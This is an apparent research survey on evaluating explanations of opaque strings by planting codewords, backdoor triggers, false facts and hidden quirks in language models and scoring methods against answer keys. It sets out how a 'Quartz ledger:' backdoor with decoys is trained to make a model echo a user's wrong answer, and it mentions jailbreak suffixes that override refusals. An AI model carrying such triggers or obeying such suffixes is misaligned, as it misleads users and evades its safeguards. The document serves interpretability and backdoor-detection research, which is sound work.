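# Testing explanations of opaque strings against deliberately planted meanings

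## Why an explanation of an opaque string needs an answer key

An opaque string is a word, code or run of characters whose ordinary meaning doesn't tell a person what it means to a language model. It may be an invented word, or a line of punctuation and word fragments produced by a search algorithm. Some of these strings have large effects. For example, an unreadable suffix can lead a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. A model will usually give a fluent answer when asked what such a string means, but it is much harder to find out whether the answer is true.

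To check whether a method explains opaque strings correctly, researchers can pick a string, teach the model an association with it (the planted meaning), and record that association (the answer key). They then see whether the explanation method recovers it. A string with a planted meaning is called a codeword.

### Tokens, embeddings and hidden states

A language model takes in text as tokens, chunks from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, while an invented word usually splits into several, which may also occur in real words. For each input token, the model looks up an embedding in a table. The embedding is a vector, typically of several thousand numbers, and is the same in every sentence where the token appears.

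These vectors then pass through a series of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates the vector at every position, partly by using information from earlier positions. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state. Hidden states depend on context, so "bank" in a sentence about rivers and "bank" in a sentence about loans start from the same embedding but develop different hidden states as they pass through the layers. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

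Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Each step slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computations, to make the desired output more probable. Many experiments train low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and keep the original weights fixed. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) train only the embeddings of new words and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

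### Strings that models can use and people cannot read

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for noise-like versions of ordinary sentences. One sentence was "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." Its noise-like version begins "Each and: algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly. seastar" and continues with scraps of code and German.

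The search starts from the sentence's own words in shuffled order, with exclamation marks thrown in. At each position the algorithm uses gradients, which estimate how a small change would affect the objective, to shortlist replacement tokens. It then draws candidates that differ from the current string in one token, keeps the best, and repeats. "Best" has an exact definition. For an original sentence S, the algorithm looks for the string

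S′ = arg max over x of Σ log P(S | x, t),

where P is the probability that a model assigns to S when it receives the string x and a reconstruction task t, such as translating x into plain language. The sum runs over the tasks and over two small open models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B.

Duan and colleagues then gave the strings to five models that were not used in the search and asked questions about them in plain English. Some strings encoded facts about fictional companies, so no model could answer from memory. The five models averaged 98% on the original sentences, 80% on the noise-like versions and 54% on the shuffled words the search started from. On simple arithmetic problems, the figures were 88%, 54% and 27%.

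Many of the original words survive in these strings, and performance fell substantially when the researchers barred those words from the search. The surviving words can't fully explain the performance, though, because the shuffled starting point contains every original word and does much worse. The models' internal vectors for the noise-like text moved towards those for the plain text mostly once the models reached the question, so the content of such a string seems to depend on what follows it, and the string may not have one fixed meaning by itself.

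Newer models can write this kind of text. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, prompted models to compress passages for another model and to ignore human readability. The compressed passages mix abbreviations, symbols and several languages. On a small set of 30 questions, paid students answered less accurately when they read the compressed text, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed accurate.

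### Where the answer key is missing

In all of this work the researchers began with a readable text. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed and McCabe, 2023) also starts with a natural prompt, then uses an algorithm to optimise unintelligible prompts, the "evil twins", to act like it. The original serves as a rough answer key, which is missing when someone finds a string in an attack log or a model coins one for its own use.

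Even an original establishes only what the whole string does and leaves open what each part contributes. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied 208 machine-made prompts of ten tokens each, all of which made the open model Pythia-6.9B produce a particular continuation. They deleted tokens one at a time and kept any deletion that left the continuation unchanged. About 73% of the prompts could lose at least one token this way. Some of the remaining tokens were fillers that could be replaced with many unrelated tokens, and others were keywords loosely linked to the output. A token-by-token explanation of such a prompt would assign meaning to tokens that don't affect the continuation.

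The same study offers the best case for optimism about human readers. Its four authors marked which tokens looked important, and those tokens did prove harder to replace, with a median of 2 substitutes that left the output unchanged, against 15 for the rest. But the authors could see the continuation while they worked, and someone who has to explain an unknown string doesn't have it.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that researchers are biased towards finding human-like concepts in models, and that a model's concepts may differ from ours even where the labels agree. Without an answer key, researchers will tend to accept an explanation that fits a familiar category, whether or not it is correct.

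### A hypothetical codeword: "zarnikol"

Suppose researchers invent the word "zarnikol" and fine-tune a model to answer in one sentence whenever a request contains the word. The training examples show short replies but never define the word. The answer key is "reply in one sentence". This example is hypothetical, but Hewitt and colleagues did train a new word that controls the length of a model's responses.

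"Zarnikol" looks like the name of a drug. That is deliberate, because it gives a wrong explanation somewhere to come from. Asked what the word means, the model might reply in any of these ways:

- "It means that I should answer in a single sentence." This is a true explanation.
- "Zarnikol is a prescription medicine, probably an anti-inflammatory." This is a surface guess, an explanation that comes from the spelling, sound or word parts of the string. A model that had never seen the training examples could have produced it.
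- "It signals that the user wants a particular style of response." This is a vague answer. It is true, but it would be just as true of a word that meant "rhyme" or "be formal", so it does not identify the planted meaning.

A reader without the key would probably pick the medicine. It is specific, and it suits the look of the word.

A tester can partly check an explanation without a key by watching what the model does. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own decisions helped other models predict their behaviour, raising prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Self-explanations are therefore informative on average, but to check one for a single opaque string, the tester has to know which prompts to try. "What is the capital of Peru?" gets a one-sentence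 answer with or without "zarnikol", so it can't show the word's effect. A tester misled by the word's appearance might try only medical questions, see short replies, and conclude that the word makes the model cautious about drugs.

### Plausible, correct, causally grounded

An explanation is plausible if it sounds reasonable to a person, as the medicine answer does. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) makes the usual distinction between plausible explanations and faithful ones, which accurately reflect the model's decision process, as a plausible explanation need not.

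An explanation is scored as correct if it matches the answer key, which assumes that the model learned what the key states. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of ground truth that can differ: the features that determine the right label in the data, and the features that actually influence the model's prediction. If every training example for "zarnikol" happened to be a science question, the model might have learned to be brief only about science. An accurate explanation of the model would then lose marks against the key. Researchers therefore have to test what the model learned before they score any explanations.

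An explanation is causally grounded if it comes from the state it describes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires that the description would have changed accordingly if the internal state had been different. A model may truthfully describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" without inspecting its own workings, because it learned that phrase from its training data. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, also require a causal connection between the internal state and the content of the report. Lindsey adds that this connection must not depend on the model's own earlier output. If the model has just given a one-sentence answer to a question containing "zarnikol", it can infer the word's effect by rereading the conversation, as could anyone else reading it.

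An experiment with planted preferences shows how much these properties can differ. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-32B to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. Each character had five preference weights, for instance for the noise and price of washing machines, which the researchers drew at random so that the model could not guess them from common sense. The training data contained only choices, and the researchers asked the model to state the weights in separate conversations. At an early checkpoint, the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the planted weights, but the weights it stated correlated at only about 0.25 with the ones its choices implied. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Someone who judged the early model only by its explanations would have concluded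 that it had learned very little.

The reverse error is possible too. Before any training on the characters, all but the smallest of the Qwen3 models in the study described their own choices better than chance. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that common sense was shaping both the choices and the descriptions. This is why a codeword experiment needs an untrained control, the same question put to the model as it was before planting. And a report can be accurate while its source lies elsewhere; the authors' name for such a model is a "correct confabulator". (They use "faithfulness" for agreement between report and behaviour and keep "grounding" for the causal link. Other papers fold both into "faithful", which makes results hard to compare by their labels.)

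### What planting can and cannot establish

Researchers can use the same answer key to score different methods. Direct questioning means asking the model in ordinary text what the string means. Neighbour reading explains the string using the vocabulary tokens whose embeddings are closest to its own. Patching copies a hidden state for the string into a second prompt that requests a description. A model called the verbalizer, either the studied model or a specially trained copy of it, then turns that state into words. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, warn that these descriptions may reflect the verbalizer's own knowledge instead of the studied model's.

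Planting a meaning gives every such test an exact target. In *Pando*, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow hidden decision rules, then tested whether interpretability tools helped an investigator recover the rules. They put the rules into the weights because a tool could have read a rule off the prompt. They concede that this makes the setup less realistic, but argue that failures are still informative because a method that struggles in a simple, favourable setting is unlikely to cope with a harder one.

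That argument is sound only if the planted case is the easier one, and training can make it harder. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined the models from *Pando* and described one trained to output a single "yes" or "no". It gave no rationale when asked to explain its decision. A version they retrained by another method gave an investigator more usable information. Other training methods leave traces in the hidden states that make the planted topic unusually easy to read. A failure or a success may therefore be partly due to the training method.

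Another limit of testing on codewords is that an answer key can contain only meanings people can write down. "Reply in one sentence" is easy to recover because English already has words for it. If Hewitt and colleagues are right that models form concepts for which humans have no word, a method with a perfect score on codewords might still be unable to explain accurately a string that acquired its role during ordinary training.

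A match with the key also doesn't establish causal grounding. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes how an intervention can make a model's report accurate through a causal path that doesn't pass through the reported state. Fine-tuning on "zarnikol" might teach a model to reply briefly and, separately, to associate the word with brevity. The model would then explain the word correctly, and would still do so if someone removed the habit and left the association. When they wrote the post, Morris and Plunkett knew of one experiment that seemed to avoid this problem. In it, Lindsey added a vector for a concept to a model's hidden states and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. A reader objected that the vector might incline the model to say yes as a way of bringing up the concept, and Morris and Plunkett amended the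 post to say that even this test might not avoid the bypass.

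## Planting a meaning and confirming that the model learned it

Researchers can plant a meaning in a model in several ways, each of which trains different parameters. The choice of parameters determines where in the model the meaning is stored, and so which explanation methods could find it.

### A new token in a frozen model

The most contained method adds one token to the vocabulary and trains only its embedding. Hewitt and colleagues proposed it alongside their argument for new vocabulary, and *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) developed it on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. The researchers chose seven simple instructions, such as answering in a single sentence, flattering the user or giving a wrong answer. A stronger model answered 700 questions under each instruction, three times per question. The researchers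 then removed the instruction and trained the new token's embedding on the question followed by "Give me a … answer", with the token in the gap and the stronger model's response as the target. The removed instruction, which never appears in the training text, is the answer key.

For a new token c with embedding E_c, training looks for

E_c* = arg min over E_c of the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻).

Here x is a prompt that contains the new token, y⁺ is a response that follows the dropped instruction, and y⁻ is the model's ordinary response to the same question. L is the loss, a number that training minimizes. The error signal passes back through all the layers, but training changes only E_c.

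The simplest loss is −log p(y⁺ | x), which falls as the desired response becomes more probable. Hewitt and colleagues got better results from a loss that also uses the ordinary response. Write

r(y) = β log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)],

where p is the model with the current embedding, p₀ is the model before training, and β is a constant that sets the scale. So r(y) measures how much more probable training has made the response y. The loss is

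L = −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) − log σ(r(y⁺)),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first term comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way of training on pairs of better and worse responses. It shrinks as y⁺ gains on y⁻. It could also shrink while both responses became less probable, as long as y⁻ lost more, and the second term guards against this by rewarding a rise in y⁺ itself. (Hewitt and colleagues print a plus sign before the starting model's part of the first term. DPO has a minus there, and the plus is probably a misprint.)

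To measure success, they tested each token on 100 new questions and calculated how far it moved the model from its default behaviour (0%) towards the behaviour in the training examples (100%).

| Planted instruction | Starting word | Preference loss | Simple loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be as verbose as possible | accurate | 37% | 4% |
| Be as concise as possible | accurate | 105% | 103% |
| Answer in a single sentence | accurate | 98% | 99% |
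| Overuse the word "like" | single | 103% | 30% |
| Flatter the user | single | 103% | 65% |
| Refuse, with an excuse | single | 95% | 79% |
| Give a wrong answer | single | 103% | 110% |
| Average | | 92% | 70% |

The single-sentence token cut the average answer from 42.9 sentences to about two. The verbosity token had the weakest effect, and almost none with the simple loss.

The starting word in the table is the existing word whose embedding the researchers copied to initialize the new token's vector. It has no connection with the instruction. Until the first training step, the model can't distinguish the new token from the starting word.

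The planted meaning can also be a property that English has no word for. In a further experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a token on responses to which Gemini, a stronger model, assigned a higher probability than to a reference response. Anyone with access to Gemini can compute whether a response qualifies. Gemma produced a qualifying response 67% of the time when asked with the trained token, and 28% of the time when given five examples instead. This is closer to a concept that people can't easily put into words, although people still wrote the rule that defines it.

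### An existing string and retrained weights

The second method leaves the vocabulary alone. Researchers take a string that the tokenizer can already spell, such as "zarnikol", and fine-tune the model's weights, or a set of low-rank adapters, on prompts that contain it. The usual loss is

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t),

where y_t is the response token at position t and y_<t is the part of the response before it. The sum runs over the response only, so the model learns how to answer prompts that contain the string and gets no practice in writing such prompts. The answer key is the rule by which the researchers produced the responses.

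Every prompt uses the same weights, so if all the training examples contain "zarnikol" and have short responses, the model can fit them by being brief everywhere. The remedy is to add contrast examples, which lack the string and keep the ordinary response. Wang and colleagues did this when they trained biases into Llama-3.1-8B, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. For each bias, they used 1,500 training examples with the relevant feature and 500 without it, and found that the contrast examples helped the model to make the behaviour conditional. Their triggers are ordinary patient features rather than opaque strings, but the same reasoning applies to a codeword.

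### A trigger phrase with decoys

Contrast examples show that the string matters, but not which part of it. A model trained on "Quartz ledger:" might respond to "Quartz", to "ledger", or to any odd phrase with a colon at the start of a prompt. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, addresses this by training on decoys, phrases that share wording with the trigger but don't change the desired answer.

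The task is to name capital cities. Many questions include a suggestion from the user, such as "What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito." Normally the training target is the correct answer, Lima. When the prompt opens with the trigger, "Quartz ledger:", the target is whatever the user suggested. The decoys are "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:", and after each the target is the correct answer. The trigger opens 12.5% of the training prompts, and the decoys appear equally often, so the trigger doesn't stand out by being common. To fit these examples, the model has to respond to the combination of "Quartz" and "ledger".

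The answer key then has two parts, the phrase and what it does. An explanation method can start from the phrase and look for the behaviour, or start from the behaviour and look for the phrase. Khilar's own method ranks tokens by how the fine-tuning changed the weights, without starting from either part or running the trained model. It gets no credit for returning a decoy. Khilar also notes that the key may not be exact, because training on one trigger plausibly makes close variants effective too, and several phrases would then be correct answers.

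Khilar trained all the transformer layers but kept the embedding table fixed. This training leaves the embedding of "ledger" and its nearest neighbours unchanged, so neighbour reading can't find the planted meaning. If training changes only a new token's embedding, that embedding contains everything the training added. Comparing neighbour reading with patching on only one of these two kinds of plant would partly determine the result in advance.

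### Soft prompts

A soft prompt is a sequence of trained vectors that takes the place of a written instruction. With the model frozen, training adjusts the vectors P = (p₁, …, p_k) to minimise

−Σ log p(y | P, x),

where the sum runs over examples of a known task, x is the input and y the correct output. The vectors go in front of the embeddings of x. If the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative, that description is the answer key.

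The method resembles training a new token, but the answer key is a less exact description of what was learned. Besides the task, twenty vectors can encode the output format, the exact label words and habits peculiar to the training set. An explanation that mentions these details may be right and still score lower against a one-line key. A soft prompt is also harder to ask about in ordinary text. A new token can go into a sentence like any other adjective, but a soft prompt has only appeared at the start of an input, so a question that places it between quotation marks uses it in a way the training never covered.

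### Planted facts

Finally, researchers can make a model treat a false statement as true. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained small models on eight false facts about baking cakes, including that the oven should be at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F) and that the butter should come straight from the freezer. They fine-tuned all the weights, in some versions on chat transcripts that gave the false advice and in others on invented documents written as if it were true. Instead of fine-tuning, researchers can edit the model directly by computing a change to a few weight matrices that makes it complete one chosen statement in the new way and leaves everything else as it was. With either method, the false statement is the answer key, and if it concerns an invented name, that name becomes a codeword.

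A model may express a planted fact only some of the time. The cake models that Szablewski and colleagues built on OLMo2-1B, an open model with public training data, expressed one of the false facts in about 23% to 34% of their answers to cake questions. Some questions may not have given the models a natural reason to mention a false fact, and the models may not have learned some of the facts. With a key of eight statements, testers have to check separately that the model learned each statement before they can expect an explanation to mention it.

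### Whether the model sees a spelling

Whether the codeword has a spelling affects what a test can show more than any of these other choices. The model receives "Zarnikol" as several familiar pieces, and their associations from other words are enough to produce the medicine answer. A new token has no letters, and the model receives only a vector. Researchers may write the token as "~singlesentence" in their notes, but the model never sees that label. If the model describes the token as an instruction to answer briefly, the description can't have come from its spelling.

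Even so, not every answer about a new token is informative. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the single-sentence token, the model described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and gave a pronunciation, even though it had no spelling to work from.

The starting word can also skew the explanation, somewhat as a spelling would. Asked about the token for overusing "like", Gemma answered "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", which are close to "single", the word the token started from, and unrelated to "like". For the wrong-answer token, which also started from "single", it answered "small", "tiny" and "little". To rule this out, a tester can ask the same question about the token before training, when it is a copy of the starting word, or train the token again from an unrelated word and see which parts of the explanation remain.

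New tokens are thus the better choice for testing whether a method can read a learned meaning at all. But the opaque strings people encounter in practice have spellings, and tests on new tokens can't show whether a suggestive spelling would lead the method to a wrong explanation. Spelled codewords can test this, as long as the key is unrelated to how the string looks. Khilar's trigger meets this condition, since nothing about quartz or ledgers suggests agreeing with a user's wrong answer.

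### Checking that the plant took

An unsuccessful plant can look successful until someone measures the model's behaviour, so Wang and colleagues define two rates. The target rate r is the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the model shows the planted behaviour. The counterfactual rate r_c is the same share on prompts with the trigger removed. A good plant has a high r and a low r_c. If both are high, the model has learned the behaviour but not its connection with the string.

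The same measurements are also needed on the untrained model, because many behaviours occur without the training. One quirk studied by Szablewski and colleagues is mentioning submarines whenever the topic is military. Gemma-3-1B did this in 15.2% of its answers to military prompts before the quirk training. One version of the training raised the rate to 77.5%, an increase of about 62 percentage points.

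Khilar measured two similar quantities on 96 prompts each. Attack success is the share of triggered prompts on which the model follows the user's wrong suggestion, and clean accuracy is the share of untriggered prompts that it answers correctly. In the main experiments these were close to 100% and 88%. On another small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, even the versions without a trigger reached only 57% clean accuracy, and Khilar reported those results separately from the main count. The effect of the decoys is worth measuring too. If "Basalt ledger:" also makes the model agree with the user, the model has learned something broader than the meaning recorded in the key.

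**Unseen prompts.** Testing on the training prompts would only show that the model memorised them. Khilar held back 24 capital-city facts for evaluation, and Hewitt and colleagues held back 100 questions. The test prompts also need new wording, because a token can depend on the sentence around it. Hewitt and colleagues trained five of their tokens with one fixed wording, "Give me a … answer". These scored 101% on average with that wording, but 75% over a set of rewordings such as "Answer in a … manner". They then trained on ten positive wordings and six negated ones, for about ten times as many steps, and added a penalty to keep the new vectors from growing unusually long. The averages rose to 106% with the original wording and 105% over the rewordings.

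This check matters for explanations because "What does … mean?" is itself a new wording. If a token works only inside one sentence, the model may answer that question poorly because its training was narrow, not because it lacks self-knowledge. Hewitt and colleagues allowed for this by including the training sentence in their questions about the token.

**Spill-over.** A new token in a frozen model can't affect ordinary text, because a prompt without the token passes through the same weights as before. Every method that changes weights needs to be tested for spill-over. Szablewski and colleagues ran each of their models on 1,000 unrelated prompts and found the planted behaviour in 0.14% of answers on average, and at most 1.0%. When the behaviour was instead given as an instruction in the prompt, it appeared in up to 12.5% of answers.

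The researchers also checked whether a planted behaviour was obvious from ordinary conversation. A language model that didn't know the behaviour read samples of each trained model's answers to unrelated prompts and tried to guess it. The guesses were useless for most models but fairly good for the OLMo models that had learned about submarines from invented documents, which the researchers dropped from their main results. Without this check, they could have credited a method that inspects hidden states with finding something any reader of the answers would have noticed.

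Wang and colleagues also test whether the training damaged the model. They measure general knowledge, the quality of ordinary chat, and whether a judge can tell the trained model's written reasoning from the original's. They also decode the difference between the two models' hidden states on unrelated web text, and count how many of the resulting words relate to the planted behaviour. The released models from *Pando*, which followed hidden decision rules, scored 86% of the original model's level on chat quality and 47% on naturalness of reasoning. Their planted behaviour was intact, so they would have passed a check of the behaviour alone.

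### What a failed plant does to the scores

Suppose researchers plant meanings for 100 codewords and the model learns 60 of them. An explanation method that recovers 90% of the learned meanings will match the planted meaning 54 times. Anyone who assumes the model learned all 100 will conclude that the method fails almost half the time. For the 40 codewords the model didn't learn, the most accurate explanation would be that the string has no special meaning, but this would be scored as wrong because it doesn't match the planted meaning.

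A meaning that the model only partly learned causes a milder version of the same problem. Gemma's verbosity token moved the length of its answers a little over a third of the way to the target. "Somewhat more detailed than usual" would therefore be a fair description of the token, even though it poorly matches the intended meaning, "be as verbose as possible". The answer key should record both what the researchers intended and what the model does in the tests, including how strong the effect is.

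A failed plant can also make a method look better than it is. One of Khilar's Qwen models lost its triggered behaviour entirely after further training on clean data, yet the ranking of weight changes still put the trigger first because the original training had left a trace. A method that detects such traces is useful for finding what someone trained into a model, but it doesn't show what the string means to the model now.

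For these reasons, researchers should decide which planted meanings the model learned from its behaviour alone, before they look at any explanation. If they discard codewords that the model explains badly, assuming it can't have learned them, every method will look better than it is on the codewords that remain. The bias would favour direct questioning most, because the model's own explanations would have helped determine which codewords were kept.

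### How the training recipe affects what a method can read

A planted meaning that passes all these checks may still be easy or hard to explain for reasons that have little to do with the explanation method. Szablewski and colleagues studied this using model organisms, which are models trained to have a known quirk so that others can practise finding it. They planted three quirks (the cake facts, a preference for Italian food and the submarine habit) in OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B.

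The researchers used seven training methods. Six of them fine-tuned a finished model on chat transcripts, invented documents or preference pairs (with DPO), using either the quirk data alone or the quirk data mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, which was closer to how a model might pick up a quirk in ordinary development, reran OLMo's original preference training on its roughly 378,000 pairs, with fewer than 2.5% changed or added. With variants and repeat runs, these methods produced 61 models. The researchers also trained 96 "students", clean models that learned the quirk only from the answers of a quirky or specially prompted model of the other family.

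The essential control was to tune the amount of training until all the models given the same quirk showed it about equally often. On test prompts, nearly all of the 61 models showed their quirk at a rate within 6 percentage points of the version with the integrated training. Differences in readability therefore can't simply reflect how strongly the models showed their quirks.

The differences were still large. One of the four tools was the logit lens, which converts a hidden state directly into vocabulary tokens, as if it had come out of the last layer. The researchers applied it to the difference between the hidden states of the quirky model and the original, and added up the probability of tokens related to the quirk. At OLMo's last layer, those tokens received 3.4% of the probability for the submarine model with integrated training and 69% for the one trained on transcripts alone. The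 quirk was much easier to detect in the second model, even though that model brought up submarines slightly less often in its answers to military prompts (75.2%, compared with 80.5% for the first).

Another tool was the activation oracle, a verbalizer trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. An investigator model that hadn't been told the quirk used the oracle's descriptions to guess it. The guesses were right 41.1% of the time for directly trained models, 16.3% for students of such models, and 5.6% for students whose teachers were trained with DPO. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data often has an unnatural style that makes the quirk easier to spot, and that students avoid this because they learn from their teachers' ordinary-sounding answers.

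The integrated version was usually among the hardest to read, but otherwise the ranking of the training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the model family. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, mixing in unrelated data made the quirk harder to read twice, easier twice, and left it about the same four times, whereas earlier work had found that mixing reliably hides a quirk. Changing the order of the training examples made little difference, which suggests that the large gaps aren't random noise. But that test used only the cake quirk, which the tools could hardly read in any version, so the results had little room to vary.

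Wang and colleagues reran the activation oracle and the logit lens on 19 of the OLMo models and checked whether their own tests for damage predicted the results. The tests predicted the logit-lens results when the lens was applied to the trained model's hidden states without subtracting the original's. Models were easier to read if they had better general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76), better chat quality (0.61) or more natural reasoning (0.58). None of the correlations was reliable for the activation oracle. The training recipe accounted for most of the logit-lens pattern, since the nine models trained with DPO were generally in better condition and easier to read than the ten trained by ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues advise caution because 19 models are a small sample.

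A difference in method may explain why the two studies seem to disagree. In the first, more realistic training tended to hide the quirk, while in the second, the models that stayed closest to the original were the easiest to read. Most of the first study's main results come from subtracting the original model's hidden states, which exposes the traces that training left. The second study's correlations come from reading the trained model by itself, which may be easier if the model still works well. The replication also shows how large the traces can be. When Wang and colleagues decoded the hidden-state differences of the two cake models trained on documents, 22% and 25% of the words related to the planted facts, although the input was unrelated web text. For the other cake models, the figure was practically zero.

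Differences in simplicity between the planted rules can also distort a comparison. In the *Pando* models, Wang and colleagues at first found that investigators were better at recovering the hidden rule when the model had kept more of its general ability. They found the same correlation for an investigator that saw only ten of the model's answers and had no access to its internals, so the model's general ability couldn't have been what helped. Rule simplicity explained the correlation, which disappeared once the researchers accounted for it. A simple rule is easier to guess and also does less damage to the model when it is trained in. A codeword experiment should therefore not treat "reply in one sentence" and a rule with three exceptions as equally hard.

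For planting, Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over ordinary fine-tuning, advise against mixing in chat data, and suggest blending the trained weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_trained.

In one of their medical models, the planted bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, while the model's medical accuracy and the naturalness of its reasoning were closer to the original model's. At q = 0.6 and below, the bias was too weak to count as planted. But better general performance doesn't reliably make a planted meaning easier or harder to explain. Among models with a racial bias, one of the tools uncovered more of the bias in those with higher medical accuracy, while among models with a gender bias, less was uncovered in those with better chat quality.

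Both studies attach behaviours to topics or to features of a patient, in models with between one and eight billion parameters. Applying their results to codewords is therefore an inference, though it would be surprising if the results didn't carry over at all. A success rate on codewords planted by a single recipe depends partly on that recipe. Nor is it an upper limit for natural strings, because some recipes produce planted meanings that the tools can barely read. A more convincing test would plant the same keys by several recipes, match how strongly the behaviour shows, and report the whole range of scores.

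Planted codewords also differ from natural associations in always having a "before" model, the one the researchers started from. A string that acquired its meaning during ordinary training usually has no such model. Szablewski and colleagues got their strongest results when a tool could compare the quirky model with the original, and results were often poor without that comparison. A method that depends on it may therefore do well on every codeword but be unusable on the strings people most want explained.

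## Scoring an explanation against the planted meaning

Once researchers know which meanings a model has learned, they need a rule for deciding whether an explanation matches the planted meaning. Shared wording alone is unreliable, because a wrong explanation can repeat most of the planted meaning's words and a correct one can use none of them. Researchers therefore use several kinds of rule. They compare the wording, have the model choose among candidate meanings, have another model grade the explanation, or replace the codeword in a prompt with the explanation and measure the effect.

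### Comparing the wording

Exact matching suits meanings that have only one right form, such as a secret word or a code, and its chance rate is often easy to work out. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained models to bring up a hidden topic, such as the NBA, whenever a prompt opened with a code that began with three particular digits. It also trained an adapter that makes such a model describe what it has learned. When the adapter was trained to report the three digits instead of the topic, it was wrong in all 100 attempts on each of five models. A guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, so 500 guesses would produce half a correct answer on average, and most likely none.

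A planted meaning such as "Reply in one sentence" has many correct wordings, and requiring an exact match would reject most of them. A looser method is to check for keywords. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, obtained descriptions of soft prompts trained on classification tasks and scored each description by the share of the task's labels it named. If the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative and the description names only "positive", the score is 0.5. Because only the labels count, one description of a news-sorting prompt, "Sports? Technology? Business? World?", scores 1 although it doesn't state a task. Extra labels don't lower the score either, so "positive, negative, or neutral" also scores 1 for the film reviews.

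ROUGE-1, a standard measure of word overlap, takes the whole text into account. In its most common form it is

overlap = 2 × shared words / (words in the explanation + words in the key),

which runs from 0 to 1. Ramati and colleagues compared each description with 8 to 10 paraphrases of the task and kept the highest score. They first removed stopwords (very common words such as "in" and "it"), because a wrong description could otherwise score well just by having the same format as a paraphrase. The results can still be perverse. Suppose the only reference is "Reply in one sentence" and the keyword is "sentence":

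| Explanation | Keyword present? | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| "Reply in one paragraph" | no | 0.67 |
| "Keep it very short" | no | 0 |
| "Do not reply in one sentence" | yes | 1.00 |

The last explanation means the opposite of the key but gets a perfect score, because the standard list of stopwords includes "not". Adding paraphrases would raise the second explanation's score, but each one also makes wrong explanations more likely to match. Word overlap can show a trend over hundreds of descriptions, but it can't determine whether a particular one is right.

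### Choosing among candidates

In a forced choice, the tester writes several candidate meanings and checks which one the model finds most probable. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) uses this method with six candidate replies, each tied to a different belief. The score of a reply r in a context c is

score(r | c) = (1/|r|) Σ log p(r_t | c, r_<t),

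where |r| is the number of tokens in the reply. Each token adds a negative number to the sum, so without the division by |r| a long reply would usually lose to a short one. The reply with the highest score counts as the model's choice. The model generates no text, which removes the need for a judge.

The difficulty of a forced choice depends on the wrong options. If "reply in one sentence" is listed with five disease names, a weak association with writing style is enough to pick it. A better list for "zarnikol" would include similar instructions, such as "reply in one word" and "reply in one paragraph", and a medicine, because the string looks like a drug name. Even then, recognising a meaning is easier than producing it, so a forced-choice score isn't comparable with a score for free descriptions.

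Another problem with yes-or-no questions is that some verbalizers tend to answer "No" whatever the question, as Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. One of them scored 50% at detecting whether a model was flattering the user, which is chance, but it gave "Yes" relatively more probability when the right answer was yes. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score for "Yes" over "No" than a randomly chosen "no" case. This verbalizer's AUC was 0.83, where 0.5 is chance.

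Scores with different chance rates need a common scale before anyone compares them. A usual adjustment is

adjusted score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance).

Half the answers right among six options gives (0.5 − 0.167) / 0.833 = 0.4, while half right among two options gives 0.

### Grading by a model judge

To score free descriptions, most researchers now give a language model the key, the explanation and a rubric, and ask it for a grade. A single grade can hide whether an explanation got only the topic right or also the details. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two with a scale from 1 to 5 in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. For models trained on false facts about baking, naming the topic earns a 2, and higher grades require specific facts, such as the oven temperature of 450 degrees.

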